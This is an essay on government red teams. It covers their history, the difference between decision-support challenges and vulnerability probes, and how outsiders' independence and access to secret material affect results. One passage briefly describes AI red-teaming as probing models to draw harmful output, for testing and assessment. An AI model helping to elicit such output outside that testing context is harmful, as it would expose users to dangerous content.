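# Outside experts in government red teams: when they improve an assessment and when their work goes unused

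## What a red team is, and who counts as an outsider

A red team is a group that an organisation asks to challenge one of its own assessments, plans or systems, often by taking the view of an adversary or a critic. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have used red teams for decades, and AI developers now use them too. Some red teams consist entirely of the organisation's own staff. Others include academics, contractors or members of the public, on the theory that people who did not write a plan will notice faults that its authors cannot. The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed the Pentagon's red teams in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), and its chairman described their record as "mixed at best".

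A red team, unlike other critics, is invited. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines it as a team formed to subject an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge. The Defense Science Board made a similar distinction when it put "free red teaming" in quotation marks to describe unsolicited criticism of US missile defence by the MIT professor Theodore Postol and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The commissioning official, whom the ministry calls the sponsor, is the person in government who asks for the red team and receives its findings. That person sets the question and the scope, lends the team authority, and has to be prepared to act on the findings.

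### Where the practice came from

The "red" in red team comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a table-top game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy, and then to Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, where red stood for the Soviet Union. Kardos and Dexter (2017) explain in *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming* that American officers of that period took the Soviet side and looked for ways to defeat American plans, a narrower practice than modern red teaming. A different use appeared in Israel after October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked and military intelligence had failed to warn of war. An official inquiry found that national leaders had received only military intelligence's assessment. According to The Jerusalem Post, one result was a Review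 Department inside military intelligence, known as Ipcha Mistabra (roughly, "the opposite view"), whose job was to argue against the service's own conclusions. Marchio (2023) recounts in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* that William Colby, then US director of central intelligence, wanted something similar, but his proposal never led to a decision. The attacks of September 2001 revived the idea in Washington. The CIA set up its Red Cell, a small unit that writes contrarian analysis, and the inquiries described by Kuperwasser (2007) in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* led to an intelligence reform act in December 2004. The most recent use is testing AI models. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

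### Two kinds of red team

That history left one name attached to two rather different activities.

A decision-support red team challenges reasoning, evidence or plans before a decision. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, reviewed the same data on foreign ballistic missiles as US intelligence agencies. It identified alternative paths that adversaries might take and reached different conclusions about the threat. Congress had ordered the review, so the invitation to outsiders can come from above the body they challenge. The Defense Science Board thought the review was perhaps the most influential outside challenge to the missile-defence programme. That judgment carries somewhat less weight because by 2003 Rumsfeld was defense secretary again and the Board was advising him.

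A vulnerability probe is an attempt to make a system or safeguard fail. Micah Zenko, who conducted more than 200 interviews for a book on red teams, described one in 2016 on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* conference call. The Department of Homeland Security took employees from their desks and told them to smuggle banned weapons or explosives through checkpoints at six American airports. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts.

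Probes and decision-support teams produce different kinds of evidence. A probe yields a demonstration. The staff responsible can hardly deny that the weapon went through, though they may deny that it matters. Zenko described military commands that dismissed successful intrusions by the National Security Agency's hackers because, the commands said, nobody off the street could have managed them. So the hackers began buying their malicious software on the open web and keeping screenshots of how they used it. A decision-support team can offer only an argument about what may be true or may happen, and the people who wrote the original assessment can go on disagreeing in good faith.

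A team that plays the enemy can be of either kind. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term red cell for a team that adopts the viewpoint or persona of an adversary or another important party, and notes that people often confuse it with a red team. Such a group may act out an enemy's response to a draft plan, which supports a decision, or attack a working network, which is a probe.

"Red-teaming" an AI model nearly always means a probe, in which participants interact with the model and try to draw incorrect or harmful output from it, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. Majumdar and colleagues argue that this is narrower than the original practice because it tests something already built. They would have red teams ask at the outset whether a problem needs AI at all, and then follow the whole system, including its users and operators, until retirement. Their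 criticism has some merit, because a set of prompts that produce dangerous answers shows only that a model can fail. A decision-support team is needed to judge whether the failure would occur often in a particular government service, whom it would hurt and whether the department should buy the system, since more prompts will not answer those questions.

### Four ways of being outside

An outsider is a red-team member who does not belong to the body under challenge. Outsiders can be distant from that body in employer, subject, access and viewpoint, and the same person can be far from it in one of these respects and very close in another.

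Having a different employer matters mostly for career reasons. A Marine lieutenant colonel told Zenko that a rising officer earns more praise for reading the boss's mind than for thinking critically, and in the armed forces the boss also writes the reports that help to decide promotion. Someone employed elsewhere escapes that pressure, at least until their contract is due for renewal. Organisations sometimes try to get the same effect with their own staff. Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023) describes the UK defence ministry's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which has the same employer as the ministry's planners but a separate role, giving the minister independent advice.

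A person's distance from an assessment's subject depends on what they know about it. A virologist is close to the subject of a biosecurity assessment even if she has never met the people who wrote it.

Access means what a person is allowed to see. A clearance is official permission to see classified information, and a professor without one may have to judge a summary of the evidence instead of the evidence itself. A vetted specialist has an intermediate arrangement, in which an outside expert enters an agreement in order to work with restricted material or systems. The most open arrangement is a public exercise, such as the DEF CON event, in which many people can take part without being chosen for specialist expertise.

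Viewpoint, meaning what a person believes and whose interests they have in mind, is harder to judge from a CV. Genuine dissent comes from someone who holds the view, while assigned dissent comes from someone told to argue it. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, who served as Colby's deputy for the intelligence community, proposed adding a clearly labelled annex of "artificial" dissent to estimates that the agencies had passed unanimously year after year. Critics inside the agencies replied that people playing this role take increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone in the room knows it is a role. Marchio notes that the study which collected these opinions drew mainly on managers and senior intelligence officers. They were not neutral, since they ran the process that a devil's advocate would have second-guessed, but their objection holds regardless of who made it.

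People are often distant in some of these ways but not others. A contractor with a clearance has a different employer but reads the same files as the officials, and may have retired from the same service and still share its assumptions. An official on loan from another department is paid by the government and may hold a clearance, but may know little about the subject and have no attachment to the plan. The airport smugglers worked for the same department as the screeners they beat. At the time of the Defense Science Board's review, the US Missile Defense Agency had a red team whose members were all British citizens. They studied the American system through unclassified US sources and any foreign ones they could find, and had no direct contact with the people building it. They were outsiders by nationality and access, even if they knew a lot about missiles.

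### Four reasons to bring one in

The most common reason to bring in an outsider is to add knowledge that the original team lacks. The commissioning official then needs a specialist as close to the subject as possible, and has to arrange access to the material, because an expert who cannot see it can contribute only textbook knowledge. The specialist's employer hardly matters, and a scientist from a government laboratory may do as well as a professor.

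When the aim is independence, a red team needs someone with no stake in the answer. The UK Ministry of Defence counts it as an advantage of external teams that they do not mind whether the plan succeeds. The leading specialist may be a poor choice, since in a small field he or she has quite possibly advised, taught or quarrelled with the people who wrote the assessment. But a team can also be too detached. The Defense Science Board's typical causes of failure include the team that the bureaucracy "captures" and the team with so little connection to the decision, or to the programme under challenge, that officials treat it as one more critic on the sidelines.

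A stand-in takes the place of an adversary or a novice and has to match that person's knowledge and means, because any further expertise spoils the test. The clearest case is the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, which the US missile-defence organisation set up after a 1992 advisory panel worried that nobody was paying enough attention to crude ways of defeating its interceptors. Each mission used about half a dozen young officers and government civilians with recent engineering degrees and no special knowledge of missile defence. They saw no classified information about the system. They were given a problem, commercial software, standard machine tools and off-the-shelf electronics, and they often built working countermeasures, several of which the programme demonstrated in flight tests. Their employer made them insiders, but they were useful because they knew so little about the system.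 Steve Elson, a former Navy SEAL, told Zenko that if testers break in with more force than any plausible enemy could bring, the defenders give up and stop learning, so testers should begin at a simple level and work up. When the adversary is foreign, the usual mistake is to miss the other side's culture and play a mirror image of one's own, which a person with long experience of that country is less likely to do.

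The remaining reason is to let people who will live with a decision speak about it. They don't need to be neutral or trained in the method. Their stake in the outcome qualifies them, though it would count against someone hired for independence. Defence writing on red teams gives this reason little attention. The UK Ministry of Defence mentions stakeholders mainly as parties whose reactions a team might explore or act out, but an official playing a worried resident is another case of assigned dissent. A real resident may raise something the official would not have thought to include.

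One person can sometimes serve two of these purposes, but the requirements often conflict, so a request for "outside experts" that doesn't say why they are needed may bring in the wrong people. The Countermeasures Hands-On Program used young graduates, and a missile engineer would have defeated its purpose. Those same graduates would have been little help to a team that was short of missile engineers.

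### True, interesting and usable findings

A finding is usable if a named official can act on it in time and within their powers. It may still be wrong, since officials can act promptly and lawfully on a mistaken criticism. Some interesting findings are not usable because they change how people think about a problem but give them nothing to do about it.

The young engineers' countermeasures were interesting, and some of them actually flew. After more than a dozen missions, however, the Defense Science Board could not tell whether they had had much impact on the missile-defence programme. It did see why similar work by other red teams at the agency had little influence. Engineers generally used those teams' descriptions of possible countermeasures only to evaluate the system. The threats that shaped the programme were the ones they designed the system to meet, which came from intelligence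 reporting.

In 1974, a senior intelligence officer asked what anyone could do with a devil's advocate's position except tell policymakers to worry. The analysts had no grounds for thinking the contrary view correct, only for thinking it possible. As a partial answer, a veteran of the office that had formerly written the national estimates suggested adding a worst-case analysis where an error in the majority judgement would do very serious harm to US interests. Policymakers can use such an analysis because they can decide how much to spend on protection against a bad outcome without believing it will happen.

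The US Air Force's red team measured success more bluntly, by whether its data altered a development plan or an acquisition programme. This is a little too strict as a test of usability, since an official may weigh a finding properly and still reject it, and the Defense Science Board noted that serious consideration does not imply acceptance. But the test does require specifying which plan the red team's work should affect, and whose plan it is.

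Somebody has to ask that question before the work starts. A knowledge broker is a person who works between researchers and officials, framing the question, running the exchange and writing up the result. The UK Ministry of Defence gives much of this job to the red team's leader, who advises the sponsor on how to use the team, makes sure members can get the information they need, checks the quality of the output and usually delivers it. A leader from outside government may do all of this carefully and still not know which official has the power to act or when the decision is due.

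## Independence: whether a challenger has to come from outside

In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published ten recommendations on how the country prepares for emergencies. In the ninth, it asked the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to introduce red teams to challenge the principles, evidence, policies and advice behind their emergency planning. According to the inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, the teams should come "from outside of government and the Civil Service".

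If read strictly, that rule excludes an official on loan from another department, however little she had to do with the plan. It would also have excluded the airport smugglers and the young missile-defence engineers, because they all worked for the government.

The argument for requiring an outside challenger is that people who work in an organisation come to share its assumptions, and anyone who doesn't is penalised for saying so. Outsiders, on this view, have neither problem, so they will challenge an assessment better than insiders can. The argument holds only if coming from outside doesn't weaken the challenge in other ways, a condition its supporters tend to leave unsaid.

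### Whether colleagues come to think alike

Zenko argues that you can't grade your own homework. At the launch of his book, he told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that people who see each other every day learn what their superiors value and begin to think alike, so a group recruited for its variety becomes less varied the longer it stays together. His example was the officers who planned the 2003 ground campaign in Iraq, whose experience led the US Army to set up a red-team school at Fort Leavenworth. They had assumed that the Iraqi military would take over once Saddam Hussein fell. They never tested the assumption, and by their own account they dismissed everyone who brought them bad news. Evidently some people did bring it, so a lack of differing views wasn't the planners' only problem.

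Zenko also cites a long-running Army survey in which colonels on their way to becoming generals scored low on openness to new ideas, compared with the American population. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show whether years of service narrowed these officers' minds or the Army promotes people who were already less open. Zenko seems to think promotion explains much of the result, since he says that officers who think differently tend to leave or are weeded out. If he is right, the Army still employs plenty of unconventional people at lower ranks and could find a challenger among them without hiring anyone.

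Some apparent blind spots are just gaps in information. Before the New York City Marathon, Zenko watched the city's police commissioner take 40 or 50 people at a table through invented emergencies, such as a drone over the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge or a hundred runners collapsing at mile 16. Staff from New York Road Runners, which organises the race, said they could divert it at any point and had alternative finish lines ready. Police officers who had guarded the marathon for years had not known this. They learned it because someone asked the organisers about their own race. The organisers were outsiders to the police, but they didn't need to be free of police habits of thought to answer.

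Assumptions can come from a person's field as well as their employer. Kardos and Dexter, who wrote their handbook for Australia's defence science agency, observe that experts develop biases over time, including the "curse of knowledge", an inability to see a problem as a newcomer would. A virologist who moves from a government laboratory to a university takes these biases with her. For a test of military equipment, Kardos and Dexter therefore recommend adding intelligent people who are not experts, but don't require them to come from outside the armed forces.

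### What dissent costs

The second part of the argument is that insiders who disagree keep quiet. Zenko says they often do in hierarchies, and that the mavericks who speak up "get hunted down and killed", meaning that their careers end. The survivors usually have a senior patron who protects them. But he weakens the case for outsiders by adding that, while some employees stay silent because they fear retaliation, most do so because they think speaking up would be pointless.

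Outside experts don't have to fear the boss as employees do, but a boss who ignores the staff may ignore them too. The red team of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator of civil aviation, shows that insiders can find and report weaknesses when that is their job. In the mid-1990s its members smuggled items past airport security using crude methods and very little surveillance, and they succeeded wherever they tried. They documented this and reported it up the chain of command, but little changed. After the attacks of September 2001, the team's leader, Bogdan Dzakovic, became a whistleblower. The obstacle was the team's superiors, and outsiders would have faced it too.

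An organisation can also make dissent easier by assigning someone to object, so that nobody takes the objections as disloyalty. American intelligence managers had doubts about this in 1974, which psychologists have since tested. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published in 2001, a person who really disagreed with the others stimulated more and better ideas than a devil's advocate did. But Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation unchallenged.

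Laboratory groups are a rough guide to a ministry, where people have careers to protect and may have spent two years writing the plan. Even if the results do apply there, they concern the critic's sincerity, which doesn't depend on who pays her. A consultant hired to attack a plan that she privately thinks is sound is still a devil's advocate. A genuine dissenter may already work in the ministry, such as an official who has opposed the plan since its first draft. He isn't neutral, however, so a commissioning official who also wants somebody with no stake in the answer may have to look for two people.

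### Whether outsiders escape the group

Hallett's findings raise a problem for her recommendation. Her report called groupthink a systemic flaw in the UK's preparations, and Civil Service World quotes her conclusion that it applied to "officials, experts and ministers alike". The experts included members of the groups that advised the government on preparedness. Members of such groups commonly work for universities or hospitals, which makes them outsiders by employment, but they still shared the consensus.

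A standing advisory group, however, exists to answer the questions that officials put to it, year after year, and its members may never feel that anyone has asked them to attack the premise. A red team comes in for a limited time with instructions to do exactly that, and outside experts might behave quite differently under those instructions. But much of that difference would come from the short engagement and the instructions, and a government could give both to its own staff.

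Outside experts may also be former insiders. The UK's 2025 defence review had three external leaders, and the Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Defence Review* reports that more than 150 senior experts took part in its "Review and Challenge" panels. Two of the leaders were George Robertson, a former defence secretary, and Richard Barrons, a retired general. They brought knowledge that few complete outsiders could have matched, and they were independent in that no minister could promote them. But they probably still held some of the ministry's assumptions.

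Being an outsider still helps, mostly against career pressure and personal investment in the plan, but it does rather little to counter assumptions that outsiders and insiders share because they belong to the same profession.

### Close enough to be heard

Zenko describes red teams as offering a "semi-independent" look and does not recommend complete independence. He counts the team's position relative to its target among the most important conditions of success. A team can be too distant. A Marine Corps red teamer told him that his team were like children at the kids' table, in a separate room of a separate building, and that nobody listened to them. A team that is too close can be captured, as the Defense Science Board described, and end up helping to carry out the mission. Zenko admits that getting the position right is very difficult, and he offers no formula for it.

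American doctrine at first seems to recommend keeping red teams apart. In May 2016, the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a non-binding note advising commanders to keep them "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff, and to send the two groups' reports through different approval chains even when both have studied the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* quotes the note at length.

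The two positions are compatible because they concern separation from different people. The note calls for distance from the analysts whose conclusions the red team may have to contradict, while the Marine was complaining about distance from the people who make decisions. A team can be separate from the analysts and still have regular access to the commander.

The note's most practical requirement concerns approval chains. If the head of analysis must sign off a paper that criticises the analysis, the criticism will probably become milder on its way up, wherever its author came from. An outside professor whose report passes through that office has less independence in practice than a captain who reports directly to the commander. None of the note's conditions requires a civilian or a contractor. Kardos and Dexter favour insiders more strongly for testing standing procedures between agencies.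 They want senior people from each function taking part, chosen for their experience of how the arrangements work.

Zenko's more recent writing supports the same view. Since publishing his book, he has become a partner at McChrystal Group, an advisory firm that sells red-team exercises and training. In *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*, Zenko (2025) warns that internal reviews often give only an illusion of careful vetting, because skilled advocates game them and leaders signal which answer they prefer. But he also maintains that almost anyone can learn to red team, and that a good exercise should include people from all levels of the organisation.

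The first claim is a reason to hire his firm for an exercise and the second is a reason to hire it for training, so he stands to gain from both. Both can still be true, since committees can fail because of how they are run, and the same employees may do much better under different rules. Zenko had earlier said that business consultants tell only success stories and blame their clients for the failures. The same caution should apply to any outside challenger's account of its own record.

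### Insiders with fresh eyes

The CIA's Red Cell is the best-known attempt to create an independent challenger inside an agency. Its members worked for the CIA but had the backing of George Tenet, then the agency's director. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he instructed them to "tell me things that others don't" and to make senior officials feel uncomfortable.

Two of the unit's memos from 2010 are public. One examined what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The other concerned West European support for the war in Afghanistan and argued that counting on public apathy might not be enough. An insider could ask either question if they had time to think about it and no duty to defend the usual answer. The memos are evidence that an internal team can raise uncomfortable subjects, but they don't show whether anyone in Washington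 acted differently as a result.

CIA analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Before the 2011 raid, several groups separately estimated the probability that he was there, and the Red Cell contributed alternative analyses. People who had spent years on the search had obvious reasons to want the lead to be real, so it made sense to ask others who had not. Because the operation was secret, almost no one outside government could be consulted.

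Separate estimates are useful because one group's mistake doesn't automatically become another's. But if every group reads the same intelligence reports, a misleading report may mislead all of them, and agreement among four groups may be little better evidence than one group's estimate. Disagreement can be more informative, because it gives the decision-maker some idea of how much the estimates depend on judgement.

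The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching guide to Zenko's book lists the Red Cell's work before the raid as a successful use of red teaming. Bin Laden was in the compound, but that doesn't show whether the reviewers did well, because his presence was compatible with estimates of both 50 and 90 per cent. If the house had been empty, the most doubtful reviewers would have received the credit, on the same evidence and reasoning. The review is better evidence that fresh insiders can re-examine a secret assessment quickly than that they improved this one.

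### An academic inside the ministry

The UK Ministry of Defence tried to combine the two approaches by putting an outsider in charge of insiders. In May 2022 it appointed Rob Johnson, who directed the Changing Character of War Centre at Oxford, to lead its new Office of Net Assessment and Challenge. Net assessment means comparing a country's strengths and weaknesses with those of its rivals. The ministry's *Announcement of new Director appointed to the Secretary of State’s Office* promised a staff of about 25, wargames and red teams, and said "independent and diverse voices" would test strategy before it took effect. The office also absorbed a directorate that had assessed British combat power for ministers since 1995.

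Johnson was only partly an outsider. He had been a soldier and had advised governments and armed forces, so he was close to the subject. But he came on secondment, and his academic career didn't depend on pleasing the ministry's planners.

He gave public evidence both before and after he left the job. In October 2022, about five months after he started, the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee asked whether recent policy had gambled on technology at the expense of numbers. He answered that technology could supply numbers, for instance through swarms of drones. He also called the Integrated Review, the government's 2021 statement of security and foreign policy, a sound document that had accurately assessed the threats (*Defence concepts and capabilities*, 2022). Two other ministry directors sat beside him, and each began by assuring the peers that he would not disagree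 with his colleague.

By May 2025 he had left, and his tone was different. He told the House of Commons Defence Committee (*The UK contribution to European security*, 2025) that the navy could perhaps get two destroyers to sea. He compared the country's ability to field a fighting force with its position in the 1790s. He put the gap in the defence budget at £10 billion to £16 billion and thought spending should rise at once from about 2.3 to 3.2 per cent of GDP.

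The evidence doesn't establish that the ministry captured Johnson or that he recovered his independence on leaving. A serving official is unlikely to contradict his minister at a public hearing, whatever he says in private, and the committees asked different questions two and a half years apart. Johnson maintained that his former colleagues would describe him as "a fierce critical friend", but outsiders have no good way to check that because the advice was private. A commissioning official may accept that privacy as a fair exchange for candour. Parliament and the public lose out, because they can't tell a fierce internal critic from a compliant one.

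The MP Fred Thomas asked Johnson whether the defence secretary had not been listening. "Did I fail? That is what you are asking," Johnson replied. He said he had tried, but there was only one of him, with a small and dedicated team. He said the main difficulty lay in how defence secretaries, the Treasury and the prime minister's office settle the defence budget. Johnson had become independent of the planners and had their minister's attention, but the minister did not have the power to make many of the changes he wanted.

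Johnson's position inside government did let him do things that a university centre could not. The ministry ran a wargame of an armed attack on the United Kingdom, and officials from across central and local government took part. It's hard to imagine many of them accepting an invitation from an Oxford professor. Even so, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates planning for emergencies, was "less than enthusiastic" because it regarded the subject as its own. It told the organisers it would have a plan by November 2024. Johnson later noticed a web page of advice for the public, but pointed out that an attack would probably cut off the electricity people need to read it. In May 2025 he knew of no national plan for defending the homeland.

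Being inside the ministry also had more mundane drawbacks. Johnson's unit had to buy through the ministry's own procurement process. Two small companies offered to help him with AI tools that might have let him reduce his staff, but he said both went out of business while the process kept starting over.

The office survived his departure with a different structure. In July 2025 Pollard, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that there were no plans to abolish it and that its roughly thirty staff would keep running red teams and wargames with external experts (Pollard, 2025, *Ministry of Defence*). Malcolm Chalmers, the defence secretary's new strategic adviser, would set its tasks and oversee its work but would not manage the staff. The deputy director, a civil servant, would run the office from day to day. Pollard said in another answer that Chalmers was not a direct replacement for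 Johnson, though he would have many of the same responsibilities.

This arrangement spares the adviser a lot of administration. It may also bring back the problem that an outside director was supposed to reduce, because staff who write an unwelcome paper for Chalmers will look to the civil service for their next job. The risk depends largely on whether their managers treat such papers as part of the work.

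Internal units are also easy to close. In 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, the British office's American namesake, which had existed since 1973. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Orders Changes to Pentagon’s Office of Net Assessment* reports that he had its civilian employees reassigned and its military staff sent to new posts. An outside team's contract can end just as abruptly, but its members still have their own institutions and can keep publishing their views.

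### How the governments answered the Inquiry

The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted that kind of protection on a larger scale. Besides outside red teams, it recommended a statutory body, independent of ministers, to advise on preparedness and assess how well the whole country was doing. A statute makes a body harder to close and lets it follow a subject for years. But a permanent body that deals with the same officials for that long is likely to develop the familiarity Zenko warns about, which is a reason to keep bringing in temporary teams from elsewhere.

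All four governments responded, and Hallett published an update on their replies in January 2025. The UK government said that it had already reviewed and strengthened its national risk assessment, "bringing in greater external challenge". That is a step towards what she had asked for, but her recommendation also covered the policies and advice that follow from a risk assessment. "External challenge" can also mean almost anything from a hostile review to a polite discussion with academics. The Inquiry had already found that outside experts could share the official consensus, so bringing them in would not be enough unless they were clearly told to attack it.

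The Inquiry's second report, in November 2025, recommended that the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, keep a register of experts from all four nations who would be willing to join advisory groups in an emergency. In its response, the UK government promised to track its commitments on a Covid-19 Inquiry dashboard. A register would make it easier to find people beyond the usual advisers, but officials would still have to decide whom to ask, and whether to ask them for advice or for objections.

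## Access: what outsiders can judge without secret information

The document that an outside expert is asked to criticize is often classified, and officials can give the expert a clearance to read it. Access can also mean knowing how officials reached their assessment or being able to question the people who wrote it, and a government can grant any of these without the others. For example, a professor may read a top-secret estimate without learning which reports its writers distrusted. An engineer can examine the method behind a scoring system without seeing secret data if officials replace every number with an invented one.

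The information a challenger needs depends on the question. To judge a claim that a foreign army has moved its missiles, a challenger has to see the evidence. To judge whether a government ranks floods and cyberattacks consistently, a challenger may need only the rules for ranking them. Finding out which possibilities were considered and dropped usually takes a conversation with the people who wrote the assessment, because finished papers seldom include rejected arguments. When a red team stands in for an adversary, its organisers may have to withhold all of this.

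### The Nth Country Experiment

The nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran a test of that last kind between 1964 and 1967. Four countries had exploded nuclear weapons when it began, and the laboratory wanted to know how hard it would be for another country, the "Nth", to design one. It assigned the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. The physicists could use only the open literature, although they worked alongside people who knew how to design a nuclear weapon.

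The experiment depended on their ignorance. An experienced designer, even without opening a classified file, would already have known which approaches did not work, whereas a new nuclear state would have to spend time finding that out. The American missile-defence programme later used young engineers for much the same reason.

The laboratory allowed the physicists one form of help. When they wanted an experiment, they described it in writing, and weapons scientists sent back a result without revealing whether it came from a test or a calculation. This gave the team some of the benefits of a test programme without access to the laboratory's files. It also made the task easier than it would have been for a real country, which would have had to do the experiments itself.

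W. J. Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) says that after about three person-years of work, the participants had a design on paper that the laboratory's experts judged credible. The US government has released the report only with heavy deletions.

One success was enough to show that a few capable physicists could do the design work without secret information. A failure would have shown much less, since another team might have succeeded. But the result didn't show that most such teams would succeed, or that a country could obtain the necessary material and manufacture the weapon. The participants also had American doctorates and the support of a well-equipped laboratory. The experiment was a reason to stop relying on design secrecy as the main barrier, but it provided little evidence of how many countries would get past the other barriers. People with intelligence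 about those countries are needed to judge that.

### Forecasters without clearances

The best-known claim that outsiders don't need secret information comes from forecasting. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament in which university teams recruited people to estimate the probability of world events, such as a leader leaving office by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its volunteers worked from public information, and the project called the most accurate 2 per cent or so of them "superforecasters".

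In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius reported in The Washington Post that the project's top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. His source was an unnamed participant in the project. Tetlock and Dan Gardner repeated the figure in *Superforecasting* (2015), and it has circulated widely since.

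The 30 per cent figure probably refers to the Brier score, which the tournament used to measure accuracy. In its simplest form, the score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives 80 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.04 on that question, and lower is better. A 30 per cent improvement would mean something like an average score of 0.14 instead of 0.20, not that the volunteers got 30 more questions right in every hundred.

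A larger difficulty is that the two groups' forecasts were combined in different ways. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, traces the evidence to an unpublished study by Goldstein and colleagues. That study compared the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where employees traded on the same kinds of question and the price served as the forecast. The project's method gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts, then pushed the average further from 50 per cent, on the theory that each forecaster holds only part of the available information and so is too cautious. The intelligence market had few trades and no such correction. When the study compared the project's own prediction market with the agencies' market, the two did about equally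 well.

Much of the advantage may therefore have come from better arithmetic, which the agencies could have applied to their own analysts' forecasts. Results from a market open to intelligence employees also don't show how much secret information improves forecasts, because the people who traded on a question may not have read the secret reporting about it. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014) and found them good, if anything underconfident, which gives some reason to doubt that analysts are poor forecasters. However, the questions differed from the tournament's and may have been easier.

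Even the draw between the two markets is impressive for people reading newspapers. It suggests that a government loses little by asking forecasters without clearance about elections, treaties and wars that the press covers closely. But the tournament could not include questions whose existence was secret, such as whether Osama bin Laden was in the compound that the CIA was watching before the 2011 raid.

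### A secret list of risks

Most government assessments contain some secrets and much that is public. For example, the National Security Risk Assessment, which the UK government told the Covid-19 Inquiry it had strengthened, is a classified list of the most serious dangers facing the country. For each danger, a government department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible, and scores its likelihood and impact. The Cabinet Office puts the results on a single chart and publishes a shorter version of the assessment, the National Risk Register.

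In January 2021 the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee (2021) took evidence on this system from four security specialists. George Robertson, the former defence secretary, asked whether the register paid too little attention to foreign threats. Suzanne Raine, a Cambridge lecturer who had worked at the government's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, answered that the witnesses were "a little bit hampered by not having seen the classified version", and Robertson said the committee was too.

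The missing document did limit some of what they could say. David Blagden, of the University of Exeter, thought the public register gave surprisingly little space to war between states. Raine couldn't find the food supply chain in it. Each might have been a serious omission, or the classified version might have covered it at length. Robertson called it "a heroic assumption" that the classified version did so, but nobody at the hearing could check.

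Other criticisms required no secret information. Simon Harwood, of Cranfield University, observed that either a hostile state or a solar storm could knock out the satellites on which navigation and banking depend. A list organised by cause would treat these as separate risks, although the country would need much the same protection against both. Blagden said the categories in an earlier assessment were "apples and elephants", because war was in the top tier and chemical, biological and nuclear attack in a lower one, even though such an attack is the worst thing a war could bring. This inconsistency was visible in the ranking itself, and secret information could not have resolved it.

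Secrecy also hindered the government's own reviewers. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, includes evidence from Ian Lisk, who chaired a partnership of public bodies that checked the assessment's treatment of natural hazards. Some of those bodies lacked the clearance to review the whole process. The committee also heard a call for a red team to challenge the assessment. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of the assessment, agreed that finding "genuinely independent but genuinely expert voices" was probably his highest priority for the next edition.

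In June 2021 the government let the committee see the less classified of the assessment's two versions. The peers concluded that the secrecy was unwarranted and that much of the information should be public. Their conclusion is stronger evidence than a complaint from people who have never seen the document, though it doesn't cover anything that was only in the more classified version. One witness had been more careful, accepting that there were good reasons for secrecy about malicious attacks but not about floods and other natural disasters.

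### What the engineers reviewed

In January 2021, the month of the hearing, the Cabinet Office commissioned another group of outsiders, the Royal Academy of Engineering, to review the method behind the 2019 assessment. The idea for the review predated the witnesses' complaints. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that he and his colleagues had suggested it in 2019, after raising concerns too late to change that year's edition.

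According to *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering consulted more than 130 people or bodies in central departments, local emergency-planning groups and other public organisations about how they made or used the assessment. It walked officials through the process in workshops and tested an alternative on flood risk. It also collected 17 case studies, including Shell's long-range scenarios and the electricity system operator's forecasts of energy demand. The reviewers knew the assessment's stated purposes and that it listed over 130 risks, but the chart they published came from the public register. It is less clear how many of the individual secret assessments they read, though this probably mattered little for most of their questions.

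They found, for instance, that officials planned around a single worst case for each risk, though different versions of a disaster might need different responses. They also identified assumptions that seemed to underlie the process, such as that preparing for the worst case would also prepare the country for milder, more likely ones. It wasn't clear that anyone had explained these assumptions to the departments contributing to the assessment. They learned this by talking to the people who filled in the forms, and an outsider could hardly have learned it from the document, classified or not.

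Several of the Academy's conclusions resembled those of groups with quite different access. The witnesses at the January hearing, who worked from the public register, had complained that it ignored the way one disaster sets off another. Vallance's network of scientific advisers, who worked inside the system, had found the same weakness. These groups talked to one another, so their findings weren't independent, but their agreement does suggest that people could see the fault without a clearance.

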